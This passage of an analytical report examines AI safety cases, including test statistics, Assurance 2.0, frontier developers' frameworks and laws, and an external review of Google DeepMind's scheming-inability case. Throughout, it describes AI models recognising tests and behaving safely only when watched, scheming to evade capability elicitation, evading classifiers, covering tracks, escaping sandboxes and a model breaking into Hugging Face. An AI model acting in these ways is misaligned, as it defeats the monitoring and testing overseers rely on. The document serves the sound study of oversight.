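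These calculations also assume that tests are independent. Suppose Model M's 3,000 runs were 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the result depended only on the scenario. The developer would have only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit would be about 1 in 10. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can matter a great deal. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes an extreme case in which a conservative assessor's confidence can eventually fall as clean runs accumulate, because the other evidence is weak and the tests may be linked.

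### How Assurance 2.0 assesses a whole argument

Statistics can handle repeated tests, but a safety case also contains reasoning that can't be tested by repetition. Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and judging such arguments, leaves probabilities until last.

Assessors first check that the argument is sound, meaning that each claim follows from the claims below it and the evidence is strong enough to treat the lowest claims as true. Any condition that a step relies on goes into a "side-claim", where reviewers can challenge it. Assessors can weigh a piece of evidence by comparing its likelihood if the claim is true with its likelihood if the claim is false. For example, a low score on a hacking exercise is strong evidence that a model can't hack only if a capable model would probably have scored higher.

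Reviewers then look for defeaters. The developer must answer each one, change the system or the argument, or show that any remaining doubt carries negligible risk. Until then, the challenged claim and everything that depends on it count as unsupported. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case stopped at this stage. If a case passes, assessors can estimate their confidence in each part and combine the estimates.

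Barrett and colleagues tried this in 2025 on the part of Goemans and colleagues' cyber inability case that relies on monitoring for new kinds of attack. They examined a claim that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim depended on three others:

- Monitoring would detect the attack within one day.
- The developer would revise the safety case within five days.
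- The developer would take the model offline within one more day.

The seven-day claim rested on three steps, each with its own evidence and side-claim. Another side-claim, that the steps would follow one another without delay, brought the total to seven elements. Barrett and colleagues gave these elements illustrative confidence levels between 60% and 90%. Multiplying the levels, which assumes the elements are independent, gave about 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero.

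To reach 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven elements. A full safety case would have many more elements. If it had 50 independent elements at 99.3% each, overall confidence would be about 70%.

Two of the elements already faced plausible defeaters. New kinds of cyberattack have gone undetected for weeks, and managers under commercial pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. The calculation did help compare them. With the illustrative figures, dealing with the detection problem raised overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while dealing with the shutdown problem raised it only to 20%.

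Barrett and colleagues also ran into a circular problem with Assurance 2.0, which allows a case to keep a residual doubt only after someone has assessed its risk. If the doubt is that monitoring might miss a new kind of attack, the assessor has to estimate the harm from an attack that nobody has imagined.

### A panel of language models as experts

Many of the probabilities in a safety case have to come from expert judgement, which other people may be unable to reproduce. Barrett and colleagues therefore tried replacing human experts with language models. They assigned 40 professional roles, such as economist or policy analyst, to 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each copy estimated a probability, received a summary of the others' answers and could then revise its estimate. The process stopped when the estimates were close together, or after five rounds.

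The researchers first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's human forecasts, meaning they more closely matched how often events happened. The panel also tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

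The panel then estimated the probability that various defeaters in the cyber case were real problems. It put the chance that cyber risks would outpace monitoring at 71%, and the chance that developers would have incentives not to shut a model down at 67%. When the researchers repeated the process ten times, most estimates varied by only a few percentage points.

That consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. All 50 "experts" were the same model, so they could make the same mistakes, and a copy assigned the role of economist doesn't have an economist's experience. Good forecasts of general events also don't show that the panel can judge a developer's monitoring system. Testing that would require many safety-case questions with known answers, and few exist. Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to remain on such panels for now, perhaps with help from language models.

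### Should anyone put a number on confidence?

Barrett and colleagues cite a review by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, which found that people who proposed methods for calculating confidence usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against historical cases. Some methods gave implausible results. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. In another study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view.

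Multiplying probabilities can also penalise careful work. A developer who identifies a hidden assumption and includes it in the argument has to multiply by another probability below 100%, so the calculated confidence falls below that of a rival who makes the same argument without noticing the assumption.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this criticism of their earlier methods. In December 2025 they stopped recommending general use of the two calculations that Barrett and colleagues had applied. Both calculations gave very low confidence in the top claim and took little account of how the argument worked. Their replacement method takes into account why an argument has several parts. If a shutdown requires three things to happen, doubt about any of them weakens the conclusion that it will succeed. But using a second method to check for the same fault can strengthen a conclusion.

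Two methods that each remove 90% of the reasons for concern will together remove 99% if they work independently, but only 90% if they remove exactly the same concerns. A class table would need to distinguish these cases, or developers could advance a model by repeating one kind of test under different names.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids the implausible results that Graydon and Holloway found in other methods, but they still put logic and the search for defeaters first and treat numbers as an additional tool. Numbers can be used to find which part of an argument contributes most of the doubt, or to judge whether another month of testing would be worthwhile. Barrett and colleagues agree that such comparisons are more useful than an absolute figure.

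Littlewood and Strigini argue more broadly for using probability. They say that doubts about assumptions and evidence exist whether or not anyone measures them, and that people who disagree about which safety practices work best already disagree about how often systems will fail. They see a benefit in learning from a calculation that confidence is low before a system goes into use. Their opponents, some of whom they respect, think that demanding numbers wastes resources and tempts people to deceive themselves.

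The objections are strongest against a rule that allows release whenever a calculation reaches, say, 95%. A developer could reach that threshold by adjusting a few subjective estimates, and nobody could yet check the result against a record of similar cases. The objections apply less to using the same calculation to find the weakest part of Model M's safety case.

### When AI tests stop measuring what matters

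All the statistical results above assume that tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that engineers have no general way to convert a failure rate from one setting to another. The problem is harder for general-purpose AI, because nobody can list everything people will ask it to do. In 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that limited internal use had exposed failures that earlier tests missed.

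Suppose 1% of the tasks people give Model M are of a kind the tests never included. In the worst case, the model fails all of them, and its overall failure rate could be slightly above 1 in 100 even if it had passed a billion tests of the other kinds. The developer would learn more from a few hundred tests of the missing kind than from another billion of the old ones.

Weak elicitation can cause a different error by making a dangerous model look incapable. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for example by giving it better instructions, extra tools or additional training. In the 2025 study by Barrett and colleagues, the panel of language models estimated a 73% chance that attackers' own datasets would undermine the cyber evaluation, and a 62% chance of a problem with evaluators' limited view of how others might enhance the model. These estimates are guesses and don't measure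 how often elicitation fails, but either problem would weaken an inability argument.

Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Model M can carry out a particular attack. If it can't, it will fail the tests. If it can, there is a 30% chance that poor elicitation will make it fail them. After it fails, the chance that it has the ability is about 23%. Repeating the same tests 3,000 times won't lower that figure if the testers make the same mistake each time. Testing by a different team with better tools might lower it, or might reveal the ability.

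A model may also recognise tests from clues such as an artificial-looking company or a task with an obvious temptation, and behave more safely than it would in real use. Ordinary safety software has no comparable way to behave differently when tested. If Model M recognised 90% of its 3,000 tests and behaved well in those regardless of what it would do elsewhere, only the other 300 would be evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

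If it recognised every test, more testing would not help. Suppose the developer starts with three possibilities:

| Possibility | Chance before testing | Chance after a very long clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Model M is safe | 80% | 94% |
| Model M is unsafe and would eventually fail a test | 15% | Almost 0% |
| Model M is unsafe but recognises tests and passes them | 5% | 6% |

Testing can rule out an unsafe model that fails the tests, but it can't distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one that passes. Confidence that the model is safe therefore stops at about 94%, and the chance that it is unsafe but passes rises slightly, to about 6%. By the formula of Bloomfield and colleagues, a 6% doubt would be far too large to support a claim that the risk is only 1 in 1,000.

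The panel's lowest estimate for any defeater was 19%, for the related danger that a model might scheme and evade the extra training testers use to bring out its abilities. Even if the true figure were a quarter of that, any safety case that relied on such tests would be left with nearly 5% doubt.

To get past this limit, the developer needs evidence that would look different if the model behaved well only in tests. Records of ordinary work during internal deployment could help, since staff do not set those tasks as tests. But the records cover only the work that staff do, and a model that responds to signs of testing might also respond to signs of monitoring.

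## What do frontier frameworks require at each stage of development?

A frontier framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. A framework's requirements depend mainly on what the model can do. Some also depend on whether the model is in training, in use by the developer's own staff or available to the public, and a few become stricter when the evidence is weak. Laws and voluntary codes add other duties. Unlike NASA's rules for its large projects, none of the rules described here sets a numerical minimum for confidence.

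### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, divides cyber abilities into three tiers. A Tier 1 model can help with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model can remove the obstacles that stop small groups from attacking on a large scale, for instance by carrying out an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A Tier 3 model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The harms that concern OpenAI include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

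Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) sets four thresholds and describes the argument a developer should be able to make at each:

| Threshold | What the model could do | What the developer should argue |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
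| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Help expert-backed teams cause far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Such teams will not become significantly more likely to do so |
| High-stakes sabotage | Plausibly use its access and autonomy to make a later global catastrophe much more likely | The model will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | Replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as AI | Neither outside users, nor company insiders, nor the model itself will be likely to cause a catastrophe |

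A later version, 3.3, revised the threshold for novel weapons, according to the policy's history as given by Anthropic (2026).

Anthropic recommends these arguments to the whole industry but does not promise to meet the standard if other developers don't. It reasons that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. If it is clearly ahead of its rivals with a model that crosses the automated research threshold, however, it does promise to make a strong argument and to delay development until it can. If Model M's developer adopted this policy, the argument it had to make would depend partly on its competitors, even though they don't affect how safe Model M is.

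The policy doesn't define a "strong" argument, but it calls for more evidence as the danger grows. While sabotage is only plausible, the safety case can be fairly simple and rely mainly on what the model cannot do. By the last threshold, AI systems may be producing much of the research behind the safety case, so the developer must also examine whether those systems could have manipulated the evidence. Aircraft software standards likewise require more evidence where a failure would do more harm, but they give assessors a list of objectives to check.

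The automated research threshold is partly numerical. Anthropic counts it as crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches twice the rate expected without AI's help and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate much more than doubles a year's gain. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at twice the rate it would be 81-fold.

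METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). If METR measured the same kind of progress as the policy does, Anthropic is close to its threshold.

### What happens when a test is inconclusive

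Developers often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed one without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out the possibility. It also treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower limit, since better tools or instructions may reveal more.

A developer with weak evidence must therefore apply the stronger safeguards until it can show they are unnecessary. But the rule does not specify how small a chance counts as "ruled out". In the earlier example of poor elicitation, Model M failed its tests but still had about a 23% chance of being able to carry out the attack. A developer that wanted the chance below 5% would apply the stronger safeguards, while one that accepted anything below 25% would not, and both could say they had followed the rule.

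Anthropic had a similar difficulty under its previous policy, which required a case about the risks of misaligned models once a model crossed a certain research threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but reported that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Under that commitment, whether a report was due depended on comparing two models, which is easier than judging whether a model has crossed the threshold.

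The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The company runs tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one, so that the company has time to prepare safeguards.

### Before and during training

Of these three developers, OpenAI has published the most detailed rules for training. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the company's September 2026 guidelines, the safety documentation for each frontier run of reinforcement learning must cover three parts of the work:

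- **Alignment training.** Staff and automated tools look for faults in the training tasks that would let a model earn a high score by cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment.** Engineers secure both the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model runs, and the research computers that host it. Teams of testers keep trying to break out.
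- **Monitoring.** Monitors must catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

A colleague then looks for gaps in the safety argument, separately assesses the risk, and writes a dissent report covering both. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, later undermines the case, the company must activate a plan to pause every affected run.

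The dissent report gives someone the job of finding defeaters, which nobody who wrote the Nimrod safety case had. The vetoes may add less than they seem to, because all three reviewers would be reading the same case and working for the same company, and could easily miss the same things. If each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time, but a tendency to miss the same flaws would lower that figure. The guidelines do give internal oversight bodies access to the case, and auditors enough access to check it. They mention no level of risk or doubt at which a reviewer must use the veto.

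OpenAI described further controls in November. According to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. OpenAI can also halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order.

Since August, OpenAI has also required close monitoring of all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one called Sol. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitors check every token (a small unit of text that a model reads or writes) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required. The 35-second halt begins only when someone gives the order, so most of the delay in stopping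 a dangerous run could come before that order.

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Any rule that applies only above a capability threshold can fail in the same way, since the developer may not realize that a model has crossed the threshold. A ban on internet access for every training run doesn't depend on a correct estimate of the model's abilities.

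The 2025 edition of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models with "high" capability, and during development as well for models with "critical" capability. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on its Astra model after finding that the model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI then announced that it would rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

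Anthropic's policy has no equivalent case for each training run. Its main documents, the Risk Reports, cover models already in use. However, its first policy required tests to leave a margin for a sixfold increase in scale. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin. Anthropic could not predict the margin with confidence using its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It considered the risk minimal at the time, but noted that it might need numerical predictions in future.

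Anthropic has nevertheless delayed training its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that pretraining, the first and largest stage, would start in January, at least six weeks late. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the main reasons were to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and to improve its alignment. The Straits Times adds that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues during the delay, and will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Outsiders can more easily check whether training started on time than whether the progress was good enough.

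The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets a more regular requirement that covers a model's whole life. Signatories must run lighter tests at trigger points based on, for example, elapsed time, training compute or wider access. Model M's developer might run a short set of cyber tests each time training compute doubled. A worrying result could lead to fuller tests long before release, but developers choose the trigger points themselves.

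### Internal deployment

Many safety policies once didn't cover use by staff, because the public had no access to the model. Staff may now give a model access to the company's code, computers and research, which makes sabotage by the model a more immediate concern than misuse by outsiders. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use.

OpenAI's governance framework lets a model continue in development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable after allowing for safety margins, and applies the same general test to release. For models that only staff use, however, the framework covers only some cases, and in those only the risk that the model will get around human oversight.

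Anthropic includes an internal model in its Risk Reports if the model could pose significant risks beyond those Anthropic has already reported. At a minimum, this applies to any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Under version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic must publish an account of how a model changes the risk analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model qualifies. Staff could therefore use the model for several weeks before outsiders could read the argument for doing so. Version 3.3 adjusted the rules for updates between full reports.

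In the next full report, the company must discuss whether any such decision still seems reasonable given what it has learned. This could produce the kind of record that cost engineers use to test their estimates, but only if each decision came with a prediction that someone could later judge right or wrong. Anthropic describes its Risk Reports as quantifying risk, but version 3.1 of the policy does not require a numerical bound or a stated confidence in one.

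Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case before the company uses a model internally on a large scale if the model has reached certain levels of ability in AI research. It treats such use much like an external launch.

Anthropic has also added a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable. Amodei wants to stop a new model from immediately helping to build its successor. The Straits Times reports that Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days, though he has suggested that Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

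A fixed wait ends on schedule no matter how much testers have learned. Suppose staff gave a new model 10,000 realistic tasks in those two weeks and it caused no serious incident. By the rule of three, they could rule out only incident rates above about 3 in 10,000 tasks, at 95% confidence. The tasks would also be of a different kind from the research that the wait had delayed.

Anthropic has at least once made access to a model depend on the evidence it had. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company had limited internal use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. METR and other outside evaluators now work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, so they could examine such a decision before release. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence,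 a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, advocates similar steps across the industry, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines apply to the companies whatever stage of development their models have reached.

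California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also covers internal use. Since January 2026, the law has required large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of this risk, normally every three months. The law lets developers decide how much risk to accept.

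### Release

Before OpenAI deploys a model covered by its governance framework, it runs a set of tests that take few resources to repeat on each new model. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a new tier. The tests only approximate real danger, so a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached that tier. OpenAI then looks at other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model and more resource-intensive tests by outsiders, and makes an overall judgement.

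If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not release the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why and describes foreseeable conditions that might invalidate the justification. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but the framework sets no maximum acceptable probability against which a reader could compare those estimates.

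The EU Code requires a fuller assessment before a developer puts a model on the European market. The developer must define measurable risk tiers, decide which risks are acceptable and include a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about the danger, the tests and the safeguards. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators.

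Suppose Model M's developer decides that solving 60% of a set of hacking exercises would put M in a higher tier. M solves 50%, and the developer's margin is 15 percentage points. M goes into the higher tier, because better elicitation might add those 15 points. With a margin of 5 points, M would stay in the lower tier. The Code requires the developer to choose a suitable margin but doesn't specify its size.

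Google DeepMind requires a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level. A company governance body must decide that the case is adequate. Models that have not reached any such level do not need a safety case, so whether the requirement applies depends on the tests used to determine if a model has reached one.

Anthropic publishes a full Risk Report every three to six months, rather than for each release. Under version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must discuss how the model changes the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit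 Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, must also approve.

Anthropic must obtain outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out information needed to judge its conclusions. The reviewers then receive an almost complete copy, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may not have a financial interest in the company. Under version 3.2, the trust may also request a review in other cases. Anthropic wants reviewers to discuss the quality of its reasoning and any disagreements. Their comments would be a natural place to state how confident they are in each main claim, but the policy does not require this.

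Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests and answers, were not good enough for more capable models. In the account Johnson quotes, Amodei does not say what detection rate the classifiers must reach before releases resume.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. Of the provisions in these laws, this ban comes closest to limiting what developers can claim. It could apply to a developer that hid a failed test, but probably wouldn't apply if the developer honestly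 put too much confidence in a test its model passed.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Because the audits are annual, a developer could train and release a model between two of them. How much to rely on the results will depend on how much access the auditors have, which AI Assurance Levels are meant to grade.

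### After release

After releasing a model, OpenAI uses automated detection, human review and investigations to decide whether it needs more safeguards. For harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, it relies more on monitoring after release than on earlier tests, because it has not yet worked out how to assess the risk in advance. Under this approach, Model M's developer could not reasonably claim much confidence about manipulation at release, even if it had a strong case on cyberattacks.

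OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases in which models behave in unexpected or concerning ways. Its training guidelines require the company to publish its findings on severe cases and to notify affected outsiders as soon as possible. Researchers must also repeat parts of the training with changes to find out what caused the behaviour. Such a finding could be a defeater for the safety cases of other models trained the same way.

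Governments set deadlines for reporting incidents. California allows 15 days for critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU Code's deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The Code also requires updated reports on a developer's most capable models, normally at least every six months.

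Under most of these duties, an incident can trigger an investigation, a new safeguard or a withdrawal, but a year without one does not formally entitle the developer to make a stronger claim. The provisional rating that Bloomfield and colleagues suggested, by contrast, could rise with experience.

### Limits that move with confidence

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may be relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Landymore reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the limits as rising "as confidence in safety measures increases".

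A confidence class would limit what Model M's developer could claim, while OpenAI's proposal would limit the model's capabilities. The proposal would still need a way to measure confidence in safety methods. Otherwise, each developer could decide for itself when to move the limit.

OpenAI's suggested measure, perplexity, covers only capability. It scores how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely ones. Scores are easy to compare if the models use the same text and the same tokens. But perplexity is weak evidence of whether a model can run a cyberattack with the right tools, or whether it would try.

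OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Amodei has suggested two ways for governments to slow development: limiting the computing power available for AI research, or blocking the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist. Johnson reports that he prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. A federal centre could decide when a pause was warranted, if Congress gave it the power. Under his proposal, an outside body would decide whether training could begin, whereas OpenAI's guidelines leave that decision to the company's own leaders.

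*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), an earlier proposal by Matteo Pistillo, comes closer to linking safety cases with phases. Pistillo recommends that developers commit to making safety cases at several milestones during development and deployment. They would choose safeguards according to what each case showed and how much confidence it supported, then revise the framework in response. Pistillo also wants frameworks to track precursory capabilities, the skills a model would need before it could do something dangerous. For a cyberattack, these might include finding a flaw and staying hidden.

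Pistillo's proposal considers phase, evidence and hazard together, but it has no table of permitted claims. If a safety case supported only modest confidence, the proposal would call for stronger safeguards. A cap on claims would also stop the developer from telling its board that the yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000.

Anthropic's experience is a warning to anyone writing such a table. Its earlier policies defined AI Safety Levels and listed specific controls for each level of danger. Anthropic still uses the levels to describe its current safeguards, but it found fixed lists "overly rigid" for future models and replaced them with arguments. It concedes that people may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and suggests that third parties should eventually judge the arguments. Anthropic's levels prescribed controls years before anyone knew what the models would be like. Anyone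 writing a table that limits claims would not have to predict which controls would work, but would still have to specify what evidence is good enough.

### How complete are the frameworks?

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices already present across the 12 frameworks would have scored 52%.

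Almost all the companies failed to set numerical limits on acceptable risk or to specify capability thresholds at which they would pause development. They also lacked systematic ways to look for unknown risks. Without a numerical limit, a safety case has no bound to support, so a requirement for 95% confidence would have nothing to apply to.

The scores are based on written policies, so a company could score well and ignore its own rules, or do careful work that it never describes. They also predate Anthropic's version 3 and OpenAI's 2026 documents. Some of the changes in those documents, such as OpenAI's rules for pausing training, would probably raise a score. Anthropic's decision to make some commitments depend on its competitors might lower one.

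### What each rule depends on

The table separates rules that depend on the development phase from those that depend on the quality of the evidence or the danger the model poses.

| Rule | Phase | Evidence | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Apply before a reinforcement learning run starts or continues | A problem that undermines the case triggers a pause | Apply to frontier runs |
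| OpenAI's governance framework | Mainly before release, with some internal use | An ability that OpenAI cannot rule out may count as present | Risk tiers |
| OpenAI's proposed shared limits | No set phase | Limits rise as safety methods improve | Overall capability relative to people |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Covers released models and some internal ones | Requires a "strong" argument, without a fixed standard | Four capability thresholds |
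| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Before a new model helps with capabilities research | Fixed length | Frontier models only |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Before general release and some large internal deployments | A governance body judges the safety case | Critical capability levels |
| EU Code of Practice | Trigger points during development, then a full assessment before release | Safety margins must allow for uncertainty | Risk tiers |
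| California's SB 53 | Separate duties for internal use, release and incidents | No set standard of evidence | Covers models above a set amount of training compute |
| New York and Illinois laws | Mostly fixed dates and reporting deadlines | Illinois adds independent audits | Main duties fall on large frontier developers |
| White House accord | Fixed dates | Outside auditors | No capability threshold for the December deadlines |
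| Frontier Safety Policies Plus | Safety cases at several milestones | Safeguards depend on confidence in the case | Precursory capabilities |

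## Do published AI safety claims match their evidence?

Under frontier frameworks, developers mostly judge for themselves whether a safety argument is good enough. Few of these arguments are public. Google DeepMind has published a structured case that one of its models could not cause severe harm by scheming, and Anthropic has published a series of reports on the risks from its models. Outside reviewers have found that some claims in both go beyond the evidence, although they have agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusions.

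### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In a safety case published in May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals.

DeepMind's argument has two parts. The first is that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and how people are running it, and being able to use that knowledge. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both parts are sound, the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, so DeepMind does not have to prove that the model's goals are good.

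For the first branch, DeepMind relied mainly on a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the second branch, it ran five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness.

### What the external reviewers found

Six people carried out the review behind *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026. Each worked on it about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They used Assurance 2.0, which team member Robin Bloomfield co-created. They tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to counter the bias that authors tend to have towards their own case.

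People under ordinary oversight have caused severe harm without unusual stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, losing the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the change went through a privileged route and the usual controls failed.

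These examples count more against DeepMind's wording than against its reasoning. Both were accidents, while the paper is about deliberate, covert harm. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But DeepMind's top claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. Read literally, that covers a misaligned model that causes a huge outage without hiding anything.

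The reviewers also described how a deployment could supply abilities a model lacked. The model could learn about its surroundings from instructions, saved notes and leaked documents instead of working them out. An engineer might give a coding agent broad access and turn off its permission prompts. DeepMind had mainly tested the model in isolation, but the model was one of 11 components in the reviewers' sketch of a deployed system.

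They then asked how much each stealth test revealed:

| Test | What the model has to do | Reviewers' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cover your tracks | Find a chance to act subversively, then remove the traces | Informative, because it combines several skills a schemer would need |
| Classifier evasion | Word prohibited content so that a monitor misses it | Informative |
| Strategic rule breaking | Break rules covertly over a long task | Limited value, since poor planning could also explain failure |
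| Oversight pattern | Exploit a pattern in how people oversee it | Weak evidence against DeepMind's claim |
| Decision sabotage | Steer a person towards a bad decision | Weak evidence against DeepMind's claim, and more a test of persuasion than of stealth |

In the decision sabotage test, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

The 11 tests of situational awareness amounted to about three distinct tests. In nine of the 11, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. One of the other two involved a broken tool, and the other involved information in log files. A model with plenty of situational awareness might still fail any of these because it used tools badly or gave up too soon.

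The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the relevant behaviour on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak support for the claims that the model lacked these abilities in real deployment.

They gave no probabilities because they thought any figures would be too subjective, but an invented example shows how the same results can support two claims so differently. Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident in each claim, and a model without the ability would fail the tests 95% of the time. A model that could be stealthy on such tasks might fail only 20% of the time, so a failure raises confidence in the narrow claim, that the model lacks this ability, to about 83%. A model that could be stealthy in real use, with better tools and more context, might still fail 60% of the time, so the same failure raises confidence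 in the broader claim to only about 61%.

### What the reviewers could not see

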